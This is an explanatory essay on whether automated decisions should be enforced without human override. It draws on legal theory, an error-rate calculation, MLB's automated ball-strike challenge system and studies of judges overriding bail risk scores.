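# Should automated decisions be enforced without human override? The case for and against rigid rules

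## Rules, discretion and override: the terms and the arguments

Under automated enforcement, a computer system's result takes effect without any further human decision. The consequence may be a cut in a welfare payment, a debt, a ban or a transfer of money. Public agencies increasingly use computer systems for routine decisions, and often an official can still review and change the result. The dispute is about systems in which nobody has that power. Supporters say that removing it makes outcomes predictable and prevents bribery and favouritism. Critics answer that every such system makes mistakes, and that when nobody has the power to stop a mistake, nobody is held responsible for the harm it causes.

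Philosophers in antiquity already argued about whether a judge should apply the law as written or fit it to the case. Many of the automated systems now in dispute are ordinary programs that carry out fixed rules written by officials, without artificial intelligence. Others use machine learning, in which software derives a formula from past cases, and that difference matters for some of the arguments.

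### One claim, five terms

Ruth, an invented claimant, cleans offices part-time for 620 a month and receives a housing benefit. Under the benefit's rules, the agency pays nothing to anyone whose wages in the previous calendar month came to more than 900. Her employer pays her on the first of each month, but one year 1 April is a public holiday, so it pays her on 31 March instead. The agency's program adds up the two March payments, gets 1,240, and cancels Ruth's April benefit.

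*Automated enforcement* means that the cancellation takes effect without anybody deciding on it. Ruth's caseworker has *discretion* if the law lets her choose between outcomes in Ruth's case, for example by allowing payment "where reasonable". She has an *override* if she can replace the program's result in this one case, before or as it takes effect. For example, she could notice the two paydays and change the cancellation to a payment, so that the rent goes out on time. An *appeal* comes later, and Ruth has to start it. If she asks for a review and wins in July, she has already been in arrears for three months. A *halt* is a power over the whole system. The head of the agency might learn that everyone with Ruth's payday has lost a month's benefit, and switch the program off or change how it counts wages. That may not help Ruth, because her April result already stands.

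An agency can have an excellent appeals tribunal and no override, and it can allow overrides without giving caseworkers discretion. Suppose the employer's software had reported a single wage twice. Ruth's actual income would then be under the limit, the program's sum would be wrong, and a caseworker with no discretion could fix it, because the rule itself entitles Ruth to the money. In the payday version, the program got the sum right and applied the rule exactly, but hardly anybody who drafted the rule would have wanted the outcome. Plenty of people who distrust discretion would accept an override for wrong sums, and the main dispute is over the payday cases. In practice the two kinds of case are hard to separate, since a caseworker who can enter "wage reported twice" can also enter it when it is false.

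### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "do not drive above 50 km/h", from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) bases the distinction on timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards. He argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for officials who later have to judge what they did. He also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them. An agency with a million near-identical claims a year therefore seems to have much more to gain from writing a rule than a court that hears one unusual boundary dispute in a decade.

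A *rigid rule* is a rule that officials or machines apply to every case that meets its conditions, with no exception for circumstances its authors did not foresee. Such a rule can fail to serve its own purpose in some cases. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), used the example of a restaurant that puts up a "no dogs" sign to spare its diners a nuisance. The sign covers too much, because it keeps out perfectly behaved dogs, and too little, because it lets in every other kind of nuisance. Schauer argues that all rules have this problem, because a rule picks out a feature that usually, but not always, goes along with what its author cares about. In Ruth's case, the rule's author cared about whether people had comfortable incomes, and the feature was money received between the first and last day of a month.

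Aristotle described the problem in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book V, chapter 10), and he blamed neither the law nor the lawgiver. Law has to speak in general terms, he wrote, and on some matters no general statement is right in every case. His remedy was equity, a correction of the law where its generality makes it fall short. The judge should decide as the lawgiver would have decided had he been present and known of the case. Aristotle compared equity to the leaden ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. The test is easy to apply to Ruth, because the drafter would surely have said "count one payday". It is much less useful when nobody can tell what the drafter would have said, because an official who claims to be applying equity may then just be doing what she likes.

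When a rule covers too much, the first remedy is to write a better rule, a step that critics of rigid rules sometimes skip when they call for an override. Kaplow insists that the choice between rules and standards is separate from the choice between simple laws and complex ones. The agency could add a clause about early paydays, which would make the rule more complicated but leave it fixed in advance and open to automation. A bad fit becomes a reason for an override only when there are no more foreseeable exceptions to add.

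Machine-learning systems only partly fit this scheme. Like a rule, a trained model has its content set before the case arrives and gives the same output for the same input. But if the model is complex, Ruth cannot read it and work out what will happen to her. She would get the consistency of a rule but lose the chance to plan, and that chance is a large part of what makes rules worth having.

### The case for no override

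The simplest argument against overrides is that similar cases should get similar results, and people with discretion do not reliably deliver that. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After a hearing, each magistrate recommends either release on a personal bond or a bond the defendant must secure with money. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate gave them the same outcome 76% of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, which the researchers call close to random guessing. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger.

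"Similar" here means similar in the court's data, which are incomplete, so part of the disagreement may reflect real differences between defendants. But missing details should also lower a magistrate's agreement with herself, and that was 21 points higher than the agreement between different magistrates. Much of the gap probably comes from who was sitting that day.

Predictable rules let people plan before any official sees their case. If Ruth knows that the agency counts wages by calendar month and makes no exceptions, she can ask her employer to pay her on 2 April. Even a bad rule lets her plan in this way, which she could not do if the outcome depended on a caseworker's sympathy.

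Preventing bribery is a different kind of reason to remove human override. If Ruth's caseworker can type "pay", she can charge dishonest claimants for typing it and honest ones by threatening to withhold it. A supervisor or a local politician can also pressure her to type it for a friend. Without that power, she has nothing to sell. Honest officials benefit too, because people have no reason to keep pressing someone who can't change the decision.

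The strength of this argument depends on who else in the process can be bribed. A briber can still approach the people who enter the program's data or who write and maintain its code. Supporters can reply that there are fewer such people to watch, and that a false entry leaves a record that can be checked, whereas a corrupt judgement about what is "reasonable" is hard to tell from an honest one. Critics can reply that someone who tampers with the code can sell thousands of results at once.

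The remaining argument, from economics and bargaining theory, is less intuitive. It holds that a person sometimes does better by being unable to change her mind. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, illustrates this with a flood plain. Suppose it would be best for everyone if nobody built houses there, and the government announces that it won't build dams or levees to protect any that go up. People can see that once the houses exist, a sensible government will protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the levees. Each of the government's decisions was reasonable in the situation it faced, but the outcome was worse because everyone knew it would be free to decide again.

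Thomas Schelling had made a related point about threats and bargains in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A seller can easily disbelieve a house buyer who says he will pay no more than $16,000. But if the buyer has made an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more, the seller has to take him seriously. Giving up the freedom to pay more gets the buyer a better price. By this reasoning, an override does damage even when nobody uses it. If taxpayers know that an official may waive the late penalty for hardship, more of them will pay late and plead hardship. Waivers that each looked kind will together have weakened the deadline for everybody.

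A rule gives this benefit only if its author cannot withdraw it, and a written rule can still be withdrawn. For example, the first Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, contained a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as the end of a binary trigger. More flexible responses took its place, and a board member contrasted them with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive told TIME that it made no sense to commit unilaterally while competitors were "blazing ahead".

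Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged to be released. This worked because other people held the rope. Anthropic, by contrast, could change its own policy. Anthropic (2026) calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* a voluntary framework, and the policy's changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read version 3 as the company giving up on hard commitments, though he thought it more honest to break them openly than to do so silently later.

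In the terms set out above, Anthropic used something like a halt, because it changed the rule rather than granting itself an exception in a particular case. That exposes a gap in the commitment argument as people apply it to public agencies. Removing caseworkers' power to override makes an agency's threats and promises firmer only to the extent that ministers and legislators also find it hard to rewrite the program. They usually can rewrite it, and most critics of automation would be horrified if they could not. The episode also leaves open whether a binding pledge would have been better. A company that could not withdraw its pledge might have had to stand still while less careful rivals went on, which is the kind of bad outcome that opponents of rigid rules worry about.

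### The case for keeping an override

Nobody can list in advance everything that will happen. The Harris County study gives some idea of how much a list would miss. For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues generated all the simple decision trees (short chains of yes-or-no questions about age, earlier warrants and the like) that fitted the magistrate's record well. None of these trees could reproduce between 2% and 33% of the decisions, depending on the magistrate. The researchers read the hearing records and charge forms for a sample of these decisions. Each was explained by an error in the data, charges outside the county that the dataset lacked, or a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned but the dataset did not record.

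A supporter of rigid rules can fairly say that better record-keeping would fix the data errors and the missing charges. It would not fix the missing particulars. In those cases the magistrates were responding to something real that a program with the same data could not have detected. The study does not try to assess whether they responded well. It argues against replacing judges with algorithms because people need someone to turn to when the formula or the data are wrong, or when the circumstances are unusual.

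Critics also argue that taking discretion away from caseworkers moves it to someone else. Michael Lipsky, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy. They have more cases than time and laws too vague to settle them, so they develop routines, and for the citizen those routines are the policy. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes how automation changed this work in student finance and traffic fines in the Netherlands. Officials first came to work through a screen that structured their choices, and the system later came to handle ordinary cases from start to finish. The choices that caseworkers used to make had moved to the people who designed the system and turned legislation into code.

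In Ruth's agency, somebody had to decide whether the statute's "wages in a month" meant wages earned or wages received. A programmer picked wages received, perhaps because the employers' data came with payment dates. That choice determined the outcome for everyone with an awkward payday, which was more power than any caseworker ever had. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of choice even where the rule looks beyond dispute. Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone, yet the league needed seven years to settle how a machine should call it, and the zone enforced by the machine in the 2025 major-league trials differed from the one in the rulebook. The paper concludes that enforcement technology is better regarded as the rule itself than as an approximation of it.

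This argument weakens the case for rigid rules less than critics tend to suppose. A designer makes each choice once, and others can inspect it. The designer does not know Ruth, so she cannot favour Ruth or take a bribe from her. Moving discretion from ten thousand caseworkers to one design team might well be an improvement if the team publishes its choices and somebody with authority over it checks them. But if the choices sit in code that nobody outside the team has read, the citizen can no longer see who is making the decision.

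That leads to the complaint that nobody who meets the affected person can answer for the result. When Ruth goes to the counter, the clerk can read out the cancellation and perhaps sympathise, but did not make the decision, may not know how the program made it, and cannot change it. The designers know how the program works but never meet her. Responsibility in the ordinary sense needs someone who can be asked for a reason and can act if the reason is bad, and here no one person can do both. An appeal eventually provides such a person, but only for claimants who understand the letter, know that they can object, and can live without the money until the hearing. Being able to give a reason does not guarantee a good decision, since the Houston magistrates could presumably each have given one even though their rulings depended on who was sitting. But a human decision-maker can also listen to a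 better reason and change the result the same afternoon.

### The debate on perfect enforcement

American legal scholars have discussed many of these questions since the 2000s as "perfect enforcement", the use of technology to secure obedience to the letter of the law. Rich (2013) gives one of the fullest treatments in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* He examines what he calls impossibility structures, government measures that stop anyone from committing an offence. A device that brakes the car at every red light qualifies, but a red-light camera does not, because a driver can still run the light and take the fine. Unlike a prison sentence or a restraining order, the device applies to everybody, without a court first finding that a particular person is dangerous.

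The camera with an automatic fine is automated enforcement as defined here, while the brake goes further. This difference affects which objections to one also apply to the other.

Rich acknowledges that the measures have benefits. Police, prosecutors and judges must choose whom to pursue and how hard, and race, gender, politics or personal animus can bias their choices. A device that works on everyone removes those choices. It also saves the cost of investigation and prison, and spares innocent people the stops and searches of ordinary policing.

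Against this, Rich weighs offences that benefit society, such as speeding to get an injured person to hospital or entering an embargoed port in a storm. The law normally deals with these after the act, through a prosecutor's decision not to pursue the case or through the defence of necessity. Neither helps if the act is impossible. An exception for emergencies is the obvious remedy, but Rich points out that any exception can be abused. The same problem arises when caseworkers can override automated decisions.

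Critics also object that laws no one can break are harder to challenge. American courts struck down the bans on interracial marriage, flag burning and gay sex in cases brought by people convicted under them. Without violations there are no defendants, who are the most effective challengers of a bad law. Enforcement also drops out of public view because there are no trials to argue about, and Rich suspects that people may not even know they have something to complain about. Stanford CIS (2010), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, collects similar worries from the internet scholars Jonathan Zittrain and Lawrence Lessig. Perfect enforcement may lock in mistakes, and it leaves no room for civil disobedience. Under it, Rosa Parks could not have defied the segregation rules on her bus, and Thoreau could not have withheld his tax.

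Some lawyers go further and defend some lawbreaking for its own sake. Fallon, in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, argues that morality and law evolve in response to violations, and that the American constitution's protection against unreasonable searches should therefore leave room for a marginal amount of illegality. Thomas (2024) argues that the state has a general obligation *not* to enforce the law, while granting that it often also has an obligation to enforce it.

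These arguments are strongest against the brake and weaker against the automatic fine. A protester who gets an automatic fine has still broken the law in public and has a penalty to contest. She needs an appeal to a body that can question the rule as well as the amount of the fine. The emergency argument depends on the kind of penalty. A court can later cancel a fine for speeding to the hospital, but a program that stops someone's income is more like the brake, because it does the harm before anyone hears the excuse.

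Rich's main example was a lock, then under development, that would stop a car from starting if it sensed too much alcohol in the driver. He imagined a husband over the limit with a wife in labour and nobody else to drive, but saw reasons for caution about adding an emergency bypass. True emergencies like this are very rare, and drunk drivers would be judging whether they faced one. Calling the police whenever a driver used the bypass would cancel much of the saving. A lock without exceptions would also encourage the husband to stay sober, which is Schelling's argument. Rich called these arguments inconclusive, and they are, but they show that a sympathetic case is not enough to establish that an override would do more good than harm.

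Wang and colleagues object that the perfect-enforcement literature took accuracy for granted. The later history of the lock supports their objection. In 2021 Congress told the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require such technology in new passenger cars, with a rule due within three years. In *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), NHTSA told Congress that there was still no rule, because no product on the market detected impairment both accurately and without any action by the driver. The need is clear, since 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes in which at least one driver was over the limit. But Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and the agency warns that even a system that is right 99.9% of the time could produce millions to tens of millions of wrong results annually.

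One error in a thousand on 227 billion trips would be 227 million errors, which is more than the agency's range, so the range presumably rests on some further assumption. The agency also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If the lock erred equally often on sober and drunk drivers, most of the people it stopped would be sober, even though it judged 99.9% of trips correctly.

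### When an override reduces error

Would a human with an override make fewer mistakes than the machine alone? The following calculation is this reference's own and comes from none of the works cited. Suppose that a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. Reviewers look at every result and may change it. They correct a share *h* of the wrong results, and they spoil a share *f* of the right ones. The error rate after review is then e·(1−h) + (1−e)·f, and the override lowers total error only if

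e·h > (1−e)·f

Take reviewers who catch 60% of the errors and spoil 5% of the correct results, and give them 10,000 claims.

| System's error rate (e) | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 495 | 535 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 475 | 675 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 850 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 |

These reviewers raise the error rate from 5% to 6.75% when they check a fairly accurate system, but lower it from 20% to 12% when they check a less accurate one. The break-even point is an error rate of about 7.7%. The reviewers are equally skilled in every row, but a more accurate system gives them more correct results to spoil, so the same override does more harm as the system improves.

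When the system is fairly accurate, it also matters more that reviewers leave correct results alone than that they catch every mistake. At a 5% error rate, reviewers who caught every mistake but still spoiled 5% of the correct results would reduce the total only to 4.75%. Reviewers who still caught 60% of mistakes but spoiled just 1% of the correct results would reduce it to 2.95%. That favours a narrow override, such as one that an official may use only when she can point to a fact missing from the data, like Ruth's second payday. Bail courts, where judges can depart from a risk score, are one source of evidence on how restrained real reviewers are. Results obtained by bribery also count towards *f*, which may rise once officials learn what an override is worth.

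The calculation so far treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but a benefit system makes two kinds. An *exclusion error* denies something to a person who is entitled to it, and an *inclusion error* grants something to a person who is not. If an error that the reviewers correct would have done *c* times as much harm as an error they add, the override is worthwhile when c·e·h > (1−e)·f. At a 5% error rate, *c* must exceed 475/300, or about 1.6. That threshold is easy to meet if the reviewers mostly rescue people like Ruth and their own mistakes mostly consist of paying people who should have got nothing, because losing a home is much worse than an overpayment that the agency can try to claim back. Even at a 1% error rate, where *c* must exceed about 8, the override might be worthwhile.

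The weights can also count against an override. Bypassing an alcohol lock that has made a mistake usually spares a sober person a taxi fare, while a mistaken bypass puts a drunk driver on the road. In this case *c* may be far below 1, because the irreversible harm comes from the override.

How much of the harm is irreversible then depends on how quickly an appeal is decided. If the agency had demanded that Ruth repay last year's benefit, but collected nothing until a tribunal had ruled, a review in July would have repaired most of the damage. But her rent was due in April, so she needed someone who could change the result before the money stopped.

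## Baseball's automated strike zone: full automation tried and not adopted

Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in North America, spent seven years testing a system that could call every ball and strike without an umpire. When the league brought the system into regular-season games in 2026, it used it only to check calls that a player disputed. It chose this limited use even though baseball should be the easiest place to enforce a rule by machine. The strike zone is a defined shape in space, cameras can locate a ball to within a fraction of an inch, and the stakes of a bad call are low.

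### The rule and the cameras

A pitcher throws the ball towards a catcher, and a batter standing between them tries to hit it. If the batter does not swing, the plate umpire, who crouches behind the catcher, calls the pitch a strike if it went through the *strike zone*, an invisible box above a slab in the ground called home plate, and a "ball" if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

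Under the definition MLB adopted in 1996, the strike zone extended from just below the batter's kneecap to halfway between his shoulders and the top of his trousers, as he stood ready to swing. A pitch was a strike if any part of the ball crossed any part of the plate within those limits. Because the zone is invisible and its height varies with each batter and his crouch, the rules gave the umpire the final say. A manager could not get a call changed by arguing, and the umpire could eject him for it.

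In Schauer's terms, the box is the feature that the rule makers chose to represent what they cared about, which was whether a batter could hit the ball. Wang and colleagues trace called balls and strikes to 1864, when teams that were ahead had learned to stall until sunset. Their pitchers threw balls that nobody could hit, and their batters missed on purpose. Calling balls and strikes made pitchers throw hittable pitches and batters swing at them.

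The Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) uses 12 high-speed cameras from the tracking company Hawk-Eye and computer-vision software to reconstruct the ball's path. It then applies a fixed rule, calling a strike if the ball touched an upright rectangle above the middle of the plate. League officials put the median tracking error at 0.17 inches and said they were 99% confident that an error would be smaller than 0.48 inches. A baseball is nearly three inches wide, so these errors matter only when a pitch grazes the edge of the zone. According to a website that grades umpires, individual umpires got between 91% and 96% of their calls right in 2025.

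### Full automation and the challenge format

MLB began testing full automation in 2019, in lower leagues where less was at stake. ABS judged every pitch, and the plate umpire heard the result through an earpiece and announced it. From 2022 the league also tested a challenge format, and from 2024 it tested only that format. The umpire calls every pitch, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call by immediately tapping his cap or helmet. The stadium screen then shows an animation of the pitch, and the system's ruling is final. A team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. Managers and coaches may not take part, according to the *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site.

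In the challenge format, the umpire makes the call, the machine can correct it, and nobody can correct the machine. This reverses the usual override, in which a human corrects a machine. A challenge is an appeal, since the player has to ask for it after the call. But it is settled before the next pitch, so it prevents the harm from a wrong call, as an override would.

In 2024 the league asked players, coaches and fans which arrangement they preferred. Among players and coaches, 54% chose challenges, 38% chose umpires alone and 8% chose full automation. Among fans the shares were 47%, 30% and 23%. Wang and colleagues conclude that both groups prefer umpires alone to full automation. That goes a little beyond the figures, which give only first choices. If about three in five of the fans who chose challenges had full automation as their second choice, fans overall would prefer it to umpires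 alone. Among players and coaches, the share would have to be about four in five, which seems unlikely given how few put full automation first.

According to the same figures, 62% of players and coaches and 70% of fans wanted the machine to have the final say on at least some pitches, though most of them did not want it to call every pitch. The umpires' view is less clear, but several league executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would prefer full automation because then nobody would scrutinise their calls.

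One reason for the preference is that full automation would make catchers' "framing" useless. Framing means moving the glove subtly as the ball arrives so that a pitch just outside the zone looks like a strike. Many players and fans regard it as an art, though an outsider might call it cheating. Framing still works under challenges, but less well. TSN (2026) reported in May that its value among the 30 best catchers had fallen by nearly 20% from the year before. Deciding when to risk a challenge also became a skill.

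### How automation changed the rule

The league's engineers could not simply program the rulebook strike zone. Wang and colleagues used press reports to reconstruct the versions of the zone that MLB tried, and chose the earliest date when the reports gave different ones.

| | Rulebook definition from 1996 | Versions tested | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Midway between shoulders and top of trousers, in batting stance | Based on height (2019), 56% of height (2021), 51% (2022), based on stance (2023) | 53.5% of standing height (2024) |
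| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in batting stance | Based on height (2019), 28% of height (2021), 27% (2022), based on stance (2023) | 27% of standing height (2024) |
| Width | Width of home plate | 17 inches (2019), 19 inches (2020) | 17 inches, the width of the plate (2023) |
| Shape | Solid box over the whole plate | Solid box (2019), flat rectangle at the front of the plate or 10 inches from its back tip (2021) | Flat rectangle at the midpoint of the plate (2023) |

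The automated zone switched from using the batter's stance to using his height because the tracking system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder, and officials worried about the reliability of the data. Height is easier to measure and stays the same from pitch to pitch.

The old definition of the strike zone gave no basis for choosing the percentages. For a batter six feet tall, the difference between 56% and 51% of height is 3.6 inches, more than the width of the ball. The league chose by testing how different zones affected play. It wanted fewer strikeouts and walks and more balls hit into play, to give fans more action. A smaller zone reduced strikeouts but raised walks by about as much. The final percentages made the zone slightly smaller than the one umpires had been calling, and strikeouts fell slightly in testing.

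The league changed the zone's shape because of curveballs. A curveball drops sharply as it crosses the plate, so it can clip a corner of the three-dimensional box and still look nothing like a strike. Such a pitch is a strike under the rulebook, and the machine called it one in 2019. Umpires rarely did, and players complained that the machine's zone felt wrong. League officials then asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes. One executive recalled umpires typically replying that after such a call "the dugouts are going to go crazy". The league flattened the box and moved it back from the front of the plate until those curveballs missed it.

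As with Ruth's two paydays, the machine applied the written rule exactly and hardly anybody wanted the outcome. In practice, the rule had always included the umpires' habits, which became visible only when a machine left them out. The league changed the rule for everybody, as Kaplow would recommend when the misfit is foreseeable, rather than giving anyone the power to make exceptions for curveballs. MLB then rewrote the official definition of the zone for 2026 to suit the machine, according to NBC Sports' *Players say MLB's robot umpires are shrinking the strike zone*.

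Wang and colleagues see something similar in speed cameras. Many cameras fine only drivers who exceed the limit by several miles an hour, partly because of measurement error and partly because police officers seldom ticket anyone for going one mile an hour over. This is why they say that the enforcement technology *is* the rule. That seems right as a description of what players and drivers experience, but it is a dangerous principle for a public agency. MLB owns both the rulebook and the machine and may change either to match the other. A benefits agency did not write the statute it applies, and if its program counts as the rule, nobody can say that the program has broken the law.

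### The first season of challenges

Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 a game, and 5,686 of them (54%) overturned the call, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. The sportswriter Tom Verducci called the system a huge success and wrote in *Tom Verducci's 10 Big Takeaways That Define the 2026 MLB Season* that it added about a minute to each game.

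Most of the umpires' mistakes probably still stood. In April, Verducci's *Eight Early Effects of ABS On MLB* reported that umpires had called 861 strikes on pitches outside the zone and that batters had got 167 of them, or 19%, overturned. Some of the rest were too close for a batter to notice. But the limit on failed challenges also gave players a reason not to challenge calls they doubted. Over the season, teams made about 1,000 challenges in each of the first three innings and won 61% of them. In the ninth inning, usually the last, they had less reason to save a challenge, and they made 1,366 and won only 40%. Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay had received 55 wrong strike calls by Verducci's count and had not challenged any of them.

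The system also seems to have affected calls that nobody challenged. Walks rose from 3.16 to 3.36 per team per game, the highest figure for a full-length season since 2009, according to KSL's *The fast get faster*. Strikeouts hardly changed. In the spring, an analyst at the statistics site FanGraphs had found that umpires were calling a zone that was smaller at the top and sides, Fox News' *MLB's new automated strike zone has created a massive unintended consequence* (2026) reported. Umpires were apparently calling fewer strikes because they now had a smaller zone to match and risked a public correction. Batters were also swinging less. These figures compare only two seasons, and pitchers threw more slowly in the earlier one, so they do not prove that ABS caused the extra walks, but it is hard to find another rule change that would explain them.

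A minor-league experiment with *checked swings*, where a batter starts to swing and tries to stop, offers a better comparison. The rulebook does not define how far he may go, so to automate the call the league had to invent a limit of 45 degrees, beyond which it counted a swing. Batters could appeal to the machine in one of the two leagues just below the majors, while umpires in the other were told the same limit but had no machine to review their calls. KSL's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?* (2026) reported that the share of swings that missed fell from 25.3% to 24.1% where batters could appeal, and from 23% to 22.9% where they could not. Batters appealed only once every four games and won just over half the time, so the overturned calls were far too few to produce the drop directly. If the two leagues are otherwise comparable, most of the effect came from people behaving differently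 because an appeal was possible.

### What carries over to benefits and liberty

The survey supports automated appeals more than human override, though opponents of rigid enforcement might cite it as evidence that people reject such enforcement even where it should work best. None of the three options let an umpire overrule the machine. The most popular option in both groups, though it fell short of a majority among fans, made the machine's answer final once somebody asked for it.

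The reasons for preferring challenges in baseball also don't transfer well to benefits decisions. Pitch framing and the suspense of a challenge are worth keeping in a game because people watch games for the contest, but no claimant benefits from having to guess whether this month's mistake is worth one of her two appeals. Umpires' mistakes fall on both teams and partly even out over a season, whereas one claimant's wrongly cancelled benefit doesn't offset another's. A player like Díaz, who never appeals, loses a few bases, but a claimant who never appeals may be unable to pay her rent.

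The preference may not last even within sport. Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) points out that tennis once had a similar, popular challenge system and has since dropped it. The article argues that if everyone agrees a machine can and should correct human mistakes, the game could avoid the mistakes by letting the machine make every call.

The league's method of settling the rule is more relevant to public agencies than the survey. The league found the curveball problem in lower leagues, listened to the people affected and fixed the rule before using it in the major leagues. Supporters of rigid rules can fairly say that an agency that tested its program this way would need fewer overrides. But the method worked in baseball for two reasons. Players could see each result and knew at once when it looked wrong, while a claimant often sees only a letter. ABS also uses only the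 batter's height and the path of the ball, so seven years were enough to find the awkward cases. Any number of circumstances can affect a claim for housing benefit.

An instant machine appeal would help Ruth if her employer had reported one wage twice, provided the machine had a second source for her pay. It would not help with the two paydays, because the machine would apply the same rule and cancel her benefit again. Decisions about liberty raise another problem. A camera can measure where a pitch went as soon as it crosses the plate, but when a magistrate decides whether to release a defendant before trial, no one can yet measure whether the defendant will return to court.

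## Bail decisions: what happens when judges override a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail until the case ends. In many courts the judge sees a *risk score*, a numerical prediction of whether the defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge may disregard the score, so the decision is not automated. But judges disregard scores often enough for researchers to estimate what would have happened if they had followed them. Those estimates are the strongest evidence against human override.

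### From a score to an override

Most of these scores are sums of points. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 American counties use, adds up whole-number weights for nine risk factors. Its designers derived the weights from 750,000 past cases, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). COMPAS is more complicated, with hundreds of inputs and a machine-learning model that outsiders cannot inspect.

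The most detailed study of overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), covers a large mid-Atlantic city that used a tool of the simpler type. The city's pretrial agency gave each defendant up to 73 points for the risk of failing to appear in court and up to 30 for the risk of a new arrest. The points depended on age, earlier arrests and convictions, pending charges, and whether the defendant was on parole or probation. Statistics on past cases determined which facts counted, but a judge could add up the points by hand.

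The agency then converted each total into a score from 1 to 6 and used a table to turn the two scores into a *release recommendation*. The agency recommended release without conditions for a quarter of defendants and release with regular check-ins, by phone or in person, for another 59%. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, whatever their other score, and these defendants made up the remaining 16%.

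Albright stresses that a recommendation combines the score's prediction with a policy choice about how much risk to accept. Two cities could use the same score and recommend jail for very different numbers of people.

An override here means that the outcome differs from the tool's recommendation. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city released 54% of the defendants the tool recommended detaining. Of those it recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail, including people who could not pay the bail the judge had set. Overall, judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases.

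Earlier research had compared formulas with judges who worked without them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) used New York City records to show that a machine-learning model could predict missed court dates better than judges did. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. Defenders of discretion could still reasonably reply that a judge who sees the score and departs from it may know something the formula leaves out.

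### The outcomes nobody sees

A judge who does not dispute the prediction may also override a recommendation because she wants to jail fewer people. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) faced this difficulty when it looked for systematic prediction mistakes by judges in New York, because researchers do not know how much risk each judge is willing to accept.

Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, a judge might release 80 of 100 defendants, 13 of whom then miss court or get arrested. The researchers compare that group with the 80 defendants who have the lowest risk scores. If only 11 of those would have missed court or been arrested, the judge could have freed as many people at less risk by following the ranking. A judge who accepts the ranking but prefers to jail fewer people does exactly as well as the algorithm on this measure, so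 her leniency does not count as a mistake.

It is hard to find the 11 because the judge jailed some of the 80 low scorers, and nobody knows whether they would have missed a hearing if released. But about 60 judges rotated through the court's day and night shifts, so which judge a defendant got was close to random, and the judges saw similar mixes of people. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score. Their cases show how that whole group behaves, including the people whom stricter judges would have jailed.

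Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the people she released. They drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For the full set of defendants, the line ended at 14.7%, the estimated misconduct rate if the court had released everyone. They repeated this for each cut-off on the risk score to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges had chosen.

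These estimates depend on extending the line correctly. A more flexible curve ends at 13.5% instead of 14.7%. The researchers therefore also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, assuming the best or worst outcomes for the few remaining defendants, and their main result changed little.

### Nine judges in ten did worse than the formula

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. Angelova and colleagues estimate that under 90% of the judges, defendants had a higher misconduct rate than they would have had if the algorithm had released the same share of them. On average, overrides added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate, an increase of about 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Their 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same 90% and 10% shares.

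They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. This is one of the least certain numbers in the paper. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The standard error of the 90% figure is 6 points.

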